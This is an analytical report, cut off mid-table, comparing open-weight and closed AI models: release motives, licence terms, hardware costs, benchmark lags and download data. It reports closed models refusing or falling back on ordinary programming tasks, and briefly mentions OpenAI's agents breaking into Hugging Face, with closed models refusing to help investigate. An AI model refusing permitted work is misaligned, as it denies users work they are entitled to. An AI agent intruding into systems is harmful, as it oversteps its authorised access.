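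The essay also promises that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases meet them. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, the software consultant Daly points out that Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes and so decides who those directors are. Daly reads the whole essay as an argument for Meta's spending. Meta expects to invest $130–145 billion this year, almost all its revenue comes from advertising, and its free cash flow fell to $784 million in the last quarter before the essay appeared. These finances give Meta a motive to promise investors a vast market for AI, but they explain its open releases less well, because Meta earns nothing directly when others run Muse Glimmer on their own computers.

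Companies that cite adoption as a reason for open release expect a widely used model to attract tools, improvements and eventually customers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes that, according to TechCentral.ie. He also wants the centre of open development to stay in the United States. Z.ai chose permissive terms for earlier models to attract as many users and developers as possible, and its annual recurring revenue reached $1 billion in July 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. This is good evidence that a company can publish its best weights and still sell access to them, but only weak evidence that publishing brought in the revenue, since nobody knows what Z.ai would have earned if it had kept its weights closed.

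Nvidia has a simpler commercial reason to release open models, because every model that people run on their own machines needs chips, and Nvidia sells most of them. Amazon and Alibaba can hope for similar gains in their cloud businesses. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint cited by UA.News, thinks open models may steer work towards a company's cloud and hardware, but that lasting revenue from this remains uncertain.

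Of the reasons given for open release, recruitment has the least evidence behind it. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that open work helped Meta hire the best people, and DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said much the same about his company that year. The claim is plausible because researchers like others to see and use their work. But Meta used very large pay packages to rebuild its AI team in 2025, and the new team's first launch was a closed model.

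### The reasons for withholding, and the pattern in what stays closed

In June 2026 Wang told Bloomberg that Meta's earlier open approach no longer suited its most advanced models. He said Meta had kept Muse Spark closed after tests early in training pointed to elevated risks, including biological ones. Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models* summarises the interview and notes that Meta was pursuing paid AI products at the same time. In October, according to TechCentral.ie, citing Bloomberg, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance, though it wants to keep offering good open alternatives. "Performance" presumably means that Meta does not want to give competitors a lead.

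Both statements are compatible with what Meta did, and neither is easy to test. Meta opened a version of Muse Spark four months after Wang had described the risks of the original, and said that it had built in "strong safeguards". The safeguards may have dealt with the danger, or Meta may have tolerated more risk once Wonder was ready and Chinese models were winning over developers. Results from the same hazard tests on the closed and open versions would help to distinguish between these explanations. Wang's rule is also in tension with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion, on the podcast *Sources*, that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, although Meta is doing the same with Wonder.

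Safety can't be the whole explanation across the industry either. If it were, labs with similarly dangerous models would tend to make the same choice. Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 as slightly better than Fable 5 at finding known flaws and published it after two weeks. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may well be right, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest, because Z.ai gives away something OpenAI sells. There is also some evidence that open-weight models help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the closed American models refused to help with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

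For at least some labs, a model's rank among the lab's own models predicts open release better than its absolute capability does. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before launching GPT-5. Meta published a small model distilled from Muse, then a large one that Meta had already surpassed. Alibaba withheld its Max versions in 2025 and did so again with Qwen4-Max. Google releases its Gemma models openly but keeps Gemini closed. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, about six weeks after launching Grok 4. Each company released something useful to outsiders but kept the product customers would pay most for.

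Moonshot AI and Z.ai are exceptions, as Meta was in 2024, because each published its strongest model. One explanation is that a company behind the leaders has less of a lead to protect and more need of attention. Mozilla's ranking for 1 September 2026, taken from the benchmark firm Artificial Analysis, has closed models in the first four places and open ones in the next four, which fits this explanation. Meta's history fits only in part. It released its best model openly in 2024, when it trailed its rivals, and kept Wonder closed when it claimed to have caught up. But it also kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, when Wang admitted that the model was behind its rivals at coding. By then Meta had also changed its AI leadership, its spending and its hopes of selling access, and a handful of companies is too few to tell which of these mattered most.

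## What outside users are allowed and able to run

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but large cloud companies need a contract with Moonshot AI to sell access to it, and hobbyists are unlikely to own a computer that could hold it. Neither limit applies to Muse Glimmer, which Meta published two weeks later. Both are open-weight models, so outsiders can't tell from that label alone what they may do with a model or whether they can run it.

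### Licence terms

DeepSeek-R1 is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the software, provided that each copy includes the copyright notice and the licence itself (Open Source Initiative, *The MIT License*).

Muse Glimmer is released under Apache 2.0, which is nearly as permissive as the MIT licence. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) requires anyone who passes the software on to mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. Unlike the MIT text, it also includes an explicit patent licence, which lets users practise for free any patent Meta holds that its own contribution to Muse Glimmer necessarily infringes. Users who sue over patents in the software lose this licence. Neither MIT nor Apache 2.0 restricts revenue, number of users or purpose.

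Meta and Moonshot AI wrote their own licences for Llama 4 and Kimi K3.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs separate permission | Nobody | Nobody | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out | Companies that sell model access and have over $20 million in revenue in any 12 months |
| Credit | Keep the notice | Keep notices, mark changed files | Display "Built with Llama" | Keep the notice; large products must display "Kimi K3" |
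| Rules on purpose | None | None | Long list of banned uses | Must obey the law |
| Termination clause | None | Patent licence only | Yes, for any breach | None |

The user limit in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) affects only a few of the world's largest consumer technology companies. It is based on user numbers from March 2025, so a company that had 600 million users then and has 800 million now can still use Llama 4 without asking Meta for permission.

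Other licence terms affect far more people. Anyone who uses Llama 4 or text it has produced to train a model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama". Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which is part of the licence, bans military uses, the operation of critical infrastructure and the removal of safety measures, so fine-tuning away the model's refusals breaks the contract. Meta may then end the licence and require the user to delete the model. But it cannot check private copies, so the ban is less likely to restrain criminals than companies with lawyers.

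Meta's policy for Llama 4 withholds rights to multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. Both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released accept images, so a start-up based there has no right to build on either. People in the EU may still use products that others have built with these models, so the restriction is narrower than the ban on use that Toscano describes.

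Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 adds conditions for large businesses to the MIT wording. A company that sells outsiders direct access to language models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if its total revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $20 million over any 12 months. Revenue from all sources counts, not only revenue from K3. A bank with far higher revenue can build K3 into its app without this agreement, because the licence exempts products that use the model only within specific features. The bank would have to display the name "Kimi K3" if the app had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Anyone can use K3 internally for free.

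Willison traces how the licence changed from Kimi K2's, which contained only the naming rule. *Kimi's Tightrope*, from the newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects), calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and expects it to apply to almost every cloud platform that resells models. In practice, the licence leaves K3 open to users, but most companies that want to sell it need a deal.

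Many uploaded models have no licence. In a 2025 talk published by the Open Source Initiative, Toscano reported that nearly 60% of the models tagged "open" or "open source" on Hugging Face had none, though elsewhere in the talk he gave the figure as about half. Apache 2.0 covered around 23%, and MIT came next. Copyright law generally reserves any right that the owner has not granted, so a cautious company will avoid an unlicensed model. But the figure measures uploads rather than use, and many of the uploads may be experiments that nobody else needed permission to use.

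### What developers disclose

A licence to study and change a model is less useful if the developer reveals little about how it made the model. The weights show a model's size and much of its design, but not its training data or how the developer chose that data.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how each company built its leading model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score was 41. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effects the models have. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, and a large overlap would inflate the model's scores on those tests.

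In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers with open-weight flagships scored higher on transparency, on average, than the other eight. IBM, with 95, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, with 66, account for this lead. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. These three, the most widely known open developers, averaged 30, slightly below the average of about 35 that the published scores imply for the eight closed developers.

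The index partly measures how much effort companies put into reporting. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and the researchers had to compile the information on DeepSeek and Alibaba themselves. Meta took part, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that its score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31. Some of that fall may be due to changes in the index, since Wan and colleagues replaced many indicators and made others stricter. The 2025 edition does not cover Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which developed the strongest Chinese models of 2026, so it can't show how well they document those models.

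### Memory and computation

To run a model at a usable speed, a computer has to keep all its weights in fast memory. The space they need is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A byte is eight bits, so a weight stored at 16 bits takes two bytes and one stored at 4 bits takes half a byte. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

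The actual download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes. K3's 4-bit format also stores a shared scaling factor for every 32 weights, which adds about 0.09 terabytes, and Moonshot AI probably stored some parts of the model at higher precision.

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's 32-gigabyte RTX 5090. At 16 bits it would take up 60 gigabytes, too much for that card, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) accordingly lists an 80-gigabyte H100 as the minimum for running Muse Glimmer at that precision. Rounding the weights to 4 bits makes a model slightly less accurate unless the developer has trained it for that precision, as Moonshot AI did with K3. Someone who runs a 4-bit copy of Muse Glimmer at home may therefore get somewhat worse results than the published scores.

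The arithmetic depends instead on the active parameters, each of which requires roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition.

| Model | Parameters | Bits each | Memory for weights | Active parameters | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 4 | 15 GB | 30 billion | 60 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 4 | 59 GB | 5.1 billion | 10 billion |
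| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 8 | 405 GB | 405 billion | 810 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 104 billion | 208 billion |

Kimi K3 needs far less arithmetic per token than Llama 3.1 405B, but more than three times as much memory. It needs so much memory because each token uses a new set of experts, which can't be predicted in advance. A user could in principle keep the weights on a disk and fetch them as needed, but this would be slow. At 4 bits, K3's active parameters take up 52 gigabytes, and a fast consumer drive reads about 10 gigabytes a second. Each token could therefore take around five seconds, and a 500-token answer more than 40 minutes.

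Running a model also takes working memory. Solaiman and colleagues estimate this at about 20% on top of the weights, and long inputs need more. Kimi K3 would therefore need nearly 1.9 terabytes in total, or at least 14 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Servers usually hold eight chips, so a buyer would need two servers with 16 chips in total. At the early-2025 price of about $32,000 each, the chips would cost about $512,000, not including other hardware, electricity and staff.

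Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it, because the software has to store corrections for the weights as well as the weights themselves. Hugging Face recommends eight H100s for fully fine-tuning Muse Glimmer. A method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which is possible on a single H100. A small laboratory or company could afford that, so many more users can adapt a 30-billion-parameter model than can run Kimi K3.

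### How far consumer hardware lags

In August 2025 Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best models of any kind are matched within 6 to 12 months by a model that fits on one top gaming card, which then cost under $2,500 (copy at Longterm Wiki). They cautioned that the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. In late November 2026, *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, contained no newer estimate for consumer hardware.

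Scores from the summer of 2026 support the caution. In Hugging Face's comparison of three models of about 30 billion parameters, the top scores were 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 60.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. Moonshot AI's model card gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 94.1% and 88.8% on the same tests. The best small models were thus 8 points behind on questions and 28 points behind on tasks. The test set-ups may differ, and points can't be converted directly into months, but a single figure for the lag clearly leaves out a large difference between kinds of work.

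### Open models on other people's machines

Most people who want to use a large open-weight model don't have to buy hardware, because other companies will run it for them. Open weights don't guarantee a low price, though. When Kimi K3's weights came out, most hosts on OpenRouter matched Moonshot AI's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Solaiman and colleagues recorded the same prices for the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, when DeepSeek v3 cost $0.27 and $1.10 and Llama 3.1 405B cost $5 and $16.

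K3's licence makes it harder for competition between hosts to bring the price down, because large hosts need a deal with Moonshot AI and, according to Interconnected, probably give it a share of their revenue. But the prices date from the day of release, and serving such a large model is expensive in any case.

Renting is the sensible choice for almost any individual. A user who sends three tokens of input for every token of output pays an average of $6 per million tokens, so the $512,000 for 16 chips would buy about 85 billion tokens. One person using a million tokens a day would take more than 230 years to use that many. A company with 1,000 such employees would take less than three months, if its machines could process tokens that quickly. Large firms therefore have a financial reason to run K3 themselves, as well as the benefit of keeping their data private.

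Instead of buying chips or paying by the token, users can also rent machines from Hugging Face by the hour. Each machine is dedicated to one customer, who chooses the cloud company, region and hardware.

Customers of a host must accept the host's terms as well as the developer's. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models and describes them as "proprietary", forbids its customers to use the models or their output to build or improve competing models. The Kimi K3 licence contains no such rule, so someone who downloads K3 may distil it into a rival product.

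### Narrower access to the strongest closed models

While the range of downloadable models grew in 2026, developers of closed models became more selective about who could use their best systems. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) announced that access would start with a limited set of organisations and extend to paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers within days. The version they received refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks and security flaws. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, although OpenAI planned to widen access through its Daybreak programme. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to Business Today.

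These arrangements differ in how long they are likely to last. A staged launch such as Astra's delays ordinary customers by days or weeks. The limits on Astra's cyber functions remain after the launch and depend on who the customer is, so customers can't remove them just by paying. The developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 don't vet people who download the weights, and the main obstacle is the cost of the hardware.

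Restrictions on the public versions also affect people who are not doing anything dangerous. In footnotes to its K3 results, Moonshot AI reports how often rival models declined a task or fell back to a less capable model. On Moonshot's own set of 80 programming tasks, some related to security, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a fallback on 13 and refused one. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10, and the older GPT-5.5 refused 3. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming projects, Fable 5 used fallbacks on 35% of tasks.

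Moonshot AI ran these tests and benefits if its competitors look overcautious. But the problem also occurs outside its tests, since an outside leaderboard, Agents' Last Exam, marked 40% of Fable 5's tasks as downgraded. Fable 5 still beat K3 by 76.9 to 72.9 on the 80 programming tasks, while K3 won by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon. The scores with fallbacks are the relevant ones for ordinary customers, but they may understate what a partner with access to the unrestricted model can do.

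## Benchmark comparisons of open-weight and closed models

Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's scores on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot AI chose the tests, and a count of wins doesn't measure how far apart two models are. For a more general comparison, researchers combine many benchmarks into one index and state the gap between open-weight and closed models in points or months.

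### Points and months

The gap in points is the difference between the best closed score and the best open score on a given date. The gap in months, or lag, is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. The lag can be long even when the gap in points is small. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla put the gap at 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024 and close to zero in February 2025. Yet *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the lag peaked in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, a closed model released 9.8 months earlier.

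The two calculations use different tests, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but the pace of closed-model progress probably explains more. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI spent much of 2023 and 2024 making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. When the best closed score barely rises for a year, a model that scores only slightly lower can be many months behind.

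A sudden jump by a closed model can widen the gap in points without changing an open-weight model's lag in time. In mid-June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, which had been public for about a week, scored 60. Its release widened the gap in points, but GLM-5.2's lag was still 3.4 months because the lag depends only on when a closed model first scored 51.

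### A worked case: Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The scale is set so that GPT-5 scores 150 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. In Epoch AI's table of May 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which was released on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6.

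When Kimi K2.6 came out with a score of 151.6, the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.7, so the gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. The lag is measured from the first closed model that scored at least 151.6. GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all fell just short, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score on 18 November 2025 with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or five months, behind when it came out.

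The score of 151.6 is an estimate, for which Epoch AI gives an interval of 148.4 to 159.3. Repeating the search from each end of that interval changes the answer a great deal.

| Score assumed for Kimi K2.6 | First closed model to reach it | Release date | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148.4 (lower end) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| 151.6 (estimate) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
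| 159.3 (upper end) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 23 April 2026 | None |

This range is too wide because it leaves out the uncertainty in the closed models' scores. The intervals for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are lopsided in the same way as the one for Kimi K2.6, reaching about 3 points below the estimate and 8 above, so much of the error is probably common to all the leading models. If Kimi K2.6's true score is 159, Gemini 3 Pro's is probably above 153.5 too.

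Epoch AI deals with this by drawing many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculating the index for each one. It then compares the open model with each earlier closed leader within the same sample, and treats the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of samples. This rule is generous, because an open model that scores lower than a closed one in 94% of samples still counts as having caught up.

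The lag also grows between open releases. Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind Gemini 3 Pro when it was released and 191 days behind on 28 May, only because time had passed. Epoch AI therefore averages the lag over every day in a period, which usually gives a longer lag than measuring it on the day of a big release.

### Epoch AI's estimates over time

Epoch AI's 2024 study of open models estimated that they lagged closed models by roughly a year. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months, or about 7 points. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, the average lag was four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

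Most of the drop in the estimated lag, from a year to three months, must come from a different way of measuring rather than from open models catching up. The three-month average covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes the year the earlier study appeared.

The increase from three months to four is also weak evidence of a change. The earlier figure of 7 points lies at the edge of the later interval, and Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results arrive. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in the October 2025 table and 147.3 in the May 2026 table, while GPT-5 is fixed at 150 by definition. The difference between these two models' scores shrank from 5.8 points to 2.7, so points in the two editions are not equivalent.

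Four months probably understates the gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. Epoch AI's average rises to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score, instead of scoring higher in just 5% of samples. The 8-point gap also fits the longer figure better, since Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

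In a separate Epoch AI series comparing countries, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This figure includes closed Chinese models and leaves out Meta's Llama models, which were among the best open ones until late 2024. It therefore doesn't measure the gap between open and closed models, though people often quote it as if it did.

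### Figures that include Kimi K3

Epoch AI's list of its work on open models runs to 29 October 2026 but contains no general update after May, so its series stops before Kimi K3. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, reports that an unofficial early ECI score for K3 fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Lambert was more impressed, judging in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, written before the weights came out, that K3 had cut the lag from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

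The most recent general measurement is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026). He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. For each open-weight model, he measured the time between the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights.

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
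|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November 2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (1 December 2026) | 175 days |

The lag did not shrink steadily across these five releases. Llama 3.1 was closer to the leading closed models in 2024 than Kimi K3 was in 2026. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days. The model scored 337, against 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, and 323 for Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Raschka gives no figure for Meta's Muse Spark Open, but if the index covers it, the model can't have scored higher than Ergo.

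An open-weight model's measured lag behind closed models can depend more on the index than on the model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index. On the same firm's Intelligence Index it scored 57, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists only Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) above it. Fable 5 had been public for 48 days when K3's weights came out, so K3's lag on that index was at most about seven weeks, unless an older closed model had also scored 57. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind on the Intelligence Index but only about three and a half months behind on the ECI, where o1-preview was the first closed model to reach its score.

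Forecasts based on one index are even less reliable. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) fitted a straight line to open models' lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not believe this forecast. When he repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks and averaged the results, the lag stayed flat at just under five months for the whole period. Raschka's measurement, published on the predicted day, showed the best open model 93 days behind.

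### Public and private benchmarks

The main objection to all these figures is that public benchmarks make open models look better than they are. Anyone can download a public benchmark's questions, so they may end up in training data, and developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Closed developers can do the same, but Lambert thinks Chinese open-weight labs focus slightly more on scores, because investors and users judge them by how well they keep up (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026).

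In spring 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose owners keep the questions secret. All 17 benchmarks had good coverage of both kinds of model.

These figures are based on a series of threshold scores on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, and each counts as a lag of 4.3 months. The analysis uses about 110 data points, which exclude cases where a missing model would probably have changed the result. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

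The way open models are hosted could exaggerate their lag behind closed models on private benchmarks. To keep their questions secret, some benchmark owners avoid the Chinese developers' own services and run the open models through other companies that promise not to store data. Those companies sometimes make small setup errors, which can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. Closed models run on their developers' own systems, so they don't have this problem.

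Some of the private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and testers had to send the questions of the reasoning test ARC-AGI to closed models through their APIs. Both kinds of exposure would favour closed models. Open models lagged most on reasoning, and all three reasoning benchmarks in the set were private, so the longer lag on private benchmarks may partly reflect what they test, not just their secrecy.

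Even so, the direction of the difference is probably right. Epoch AI also says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and gives this as a reason its own four-month estimate may be too low. Its specialised tests also found longer lags, of about seven months in interpreting photos of half-built IKEA furniture and, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, six to seven months in cyber capability.

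One private test gives a shorter lag. METR, a research nonprofit, rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026 and put the lag at 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. In Mozilla's fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would soon overtake closed ones, so the fit may hold only for a short period.

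### How quickly open models catch up in each era

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis object to putting every model on one scale. Developers lose interest in a benchmark once most models do well on it, so a test that separated the models of 2023 is useless for comparing those of 2026. The researchers instead divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and choose about four benchmarks for each. They set the best result in an era to 100 and score each model by its average relative to that.

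Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. No open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview began the reasoning era in September 2024, and DeepSeek's updated R1 matched it 8.5 months later. Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5, their starting point for the agent era, after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

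Three eras are a small sample for a trend, and the result for the last one depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which is well over half of 8.5 months. The method also measures the time to match the first strong model of an era, while the leading closed developers release newer models every 51 days on average. This catch-up time could therefore fall even if open models stayed equally far behind the best closed model.

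The same analysts found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their agent benchmarks, but still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks. Lambert also finds, in Interconnects, that closed models are more robust than open ones with similar scores, particularly when one person keeps giving the model new kinds of problems. He expects open models to do better in repetitive automated work, where a company can test a model on its exact task before adopting it.

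These preferences agree with the private benchmarks, though they are not measurements and may reflect daily users' familiarity with Claude. A reasonable reading of the 2026 evidence is that the best open model is two to five months behind closed models on work that resembles the public tests. The lag is probably longer on unfamiliar work, perhaps six to ten months.

### Does compute explain the gap?

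Epoch AI's estimates show that the link between training compute and benchmark scores can be weak, so closed developers' far greater computing power does not necessarily give them a large or growing lead.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.9 |
| GPT-4.5 (closed) | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
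| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than GPT-4.5 with about a hundredth of the compute, because DeepSeek had trained it to reason at length before answering and OpenAI had not trained GPT-4.5 to do so. Kimi K2.5, released five and a half months after GPT-5, came within two points of it with about an eleventh of the compute. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so the elevenfold ratio could be badly wrong, but the hundredfold difference between R1 and GPT-4.5 is too large to be entirely estimation error.

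Lambert calls it surprising that the difference in compute has not produced a growing lead. He suggests several reasons. Chinese labs have had fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training. They have also made their models more efficient, and Moonshot AI claims that changes in design, data and training gave Kimi K3 about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2. Most importantly, catching up takes less compute than leading, because a closed developer uses much of its compute on experiments that fail, while a follower can see from the leader's products which approaches work.

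This last explanation also accounts for the remaining gap. A lab that waits to learn what works will release its version later, however efficiently it trains. Compute may matter more if progress comes to depend on feedback from many people using a model at work. Lambert expects closed labs to pull ahead in this area. He also expects Chinese labs to run into funding difficulties that would affect their models three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November 2026 gives no sign of this yet.

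### Distillation

A follower can also learn from a leader's model by training on its answers, a practice called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through fake accounts. It is hard to establish whether distillation explains the short lag, because nobody outside the labs can inspect the training data.

Cloutier and colleagues list distillation as one reason that no advance stays secret for long. Lambert accepts that it helps Chinese labs, especially with benchmark scores, but calls it "not a panacea". He argues that distillation from American models contributed relatively little, if anything, to Kimi K3, and that restrictions such as the proposed penalties for distillation would not decide the balance between open and closed models. His evidence is mostly K3's strength, along with what he saw of the team when he visited Moonshot AI.

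K3's strength doesn't settle the matter because, as Lambert notes, a distilled model can outperform the model it learned from. The dates are more informative, since Moonshot AI launched K3 about five weeks after Fable 5 became public, which left little time to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. K3 could still have learned from older closed models. But Moonshot AI also needed an efficient design and the ability to run a very large training programme, which distillation doesn't supply.

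Distillation probably shortens the lag somewhat but is not the main reason the lag is short. A better test would be for closed developers to block suspected distillers effectively and see whether the distillers' next models fall further behind. If the lag stays the same, Lambert is right.

### Closed models that nobody outside can use

Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, and Epoch AI can include only those with enough public benchmark results. Both therefore start measuring some time after the developer first had the capability. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the public got access to Fable 5.

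Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable 5's public release, or 289 days (about nine and a half months) after mid-February. The second figure is unfair to Amazon, which must also have had Ergo for some time before publishing it. Only the difference between the two developers' delays should be added to the 175-day lag, and Amazon's delay is unknown.

Delays of this kind can't explain why open models seem to catch up faster than they did in 2023, since GPT-4's delay was longer than the one assumed for Mythos. But they do mean that the right way to measure the lag depends on the purpose. A company choosing a model needs to compare open models with the closed ones it can buy. Someone estimating how long society has to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes downloadable should count from when a closed lab first had it, which gives a longer lag. If closed developers hold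 back their best models for longer, the lag measured from public release will shrink even if open models improve no faster.

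## Downloads, adaptations and other usage data

Nobody keeps a register of who runs downloaded weights, so researchers measure use indirectly. They count downloads, adapted versions that people upload, requests that pass through a marketplace, and models that scientists report using in their papers. All four kinds of data show Chinese open-weight models gaining ground quickly in 2025 and 2026, but the overall use of open models is much harder to estimate from them.

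### Downloads

Most developers share open-weight models through Hugging Face. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed the site's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. (Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face.) They counted at most one download per user per day, so that scripts repeatedly fetching the same file would not inflate the counts, and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

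Even then, the counts made old models look far more popular than they were. For example, automatic tests of vLLM, a program for running language models, repeatedly download the small model OPT-125M, though hardly anyone uses it for anything else. When calculating each country's share, the researchers therefore count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

| Developer's country or type | All years | Models created August 2024 – August 2025 |
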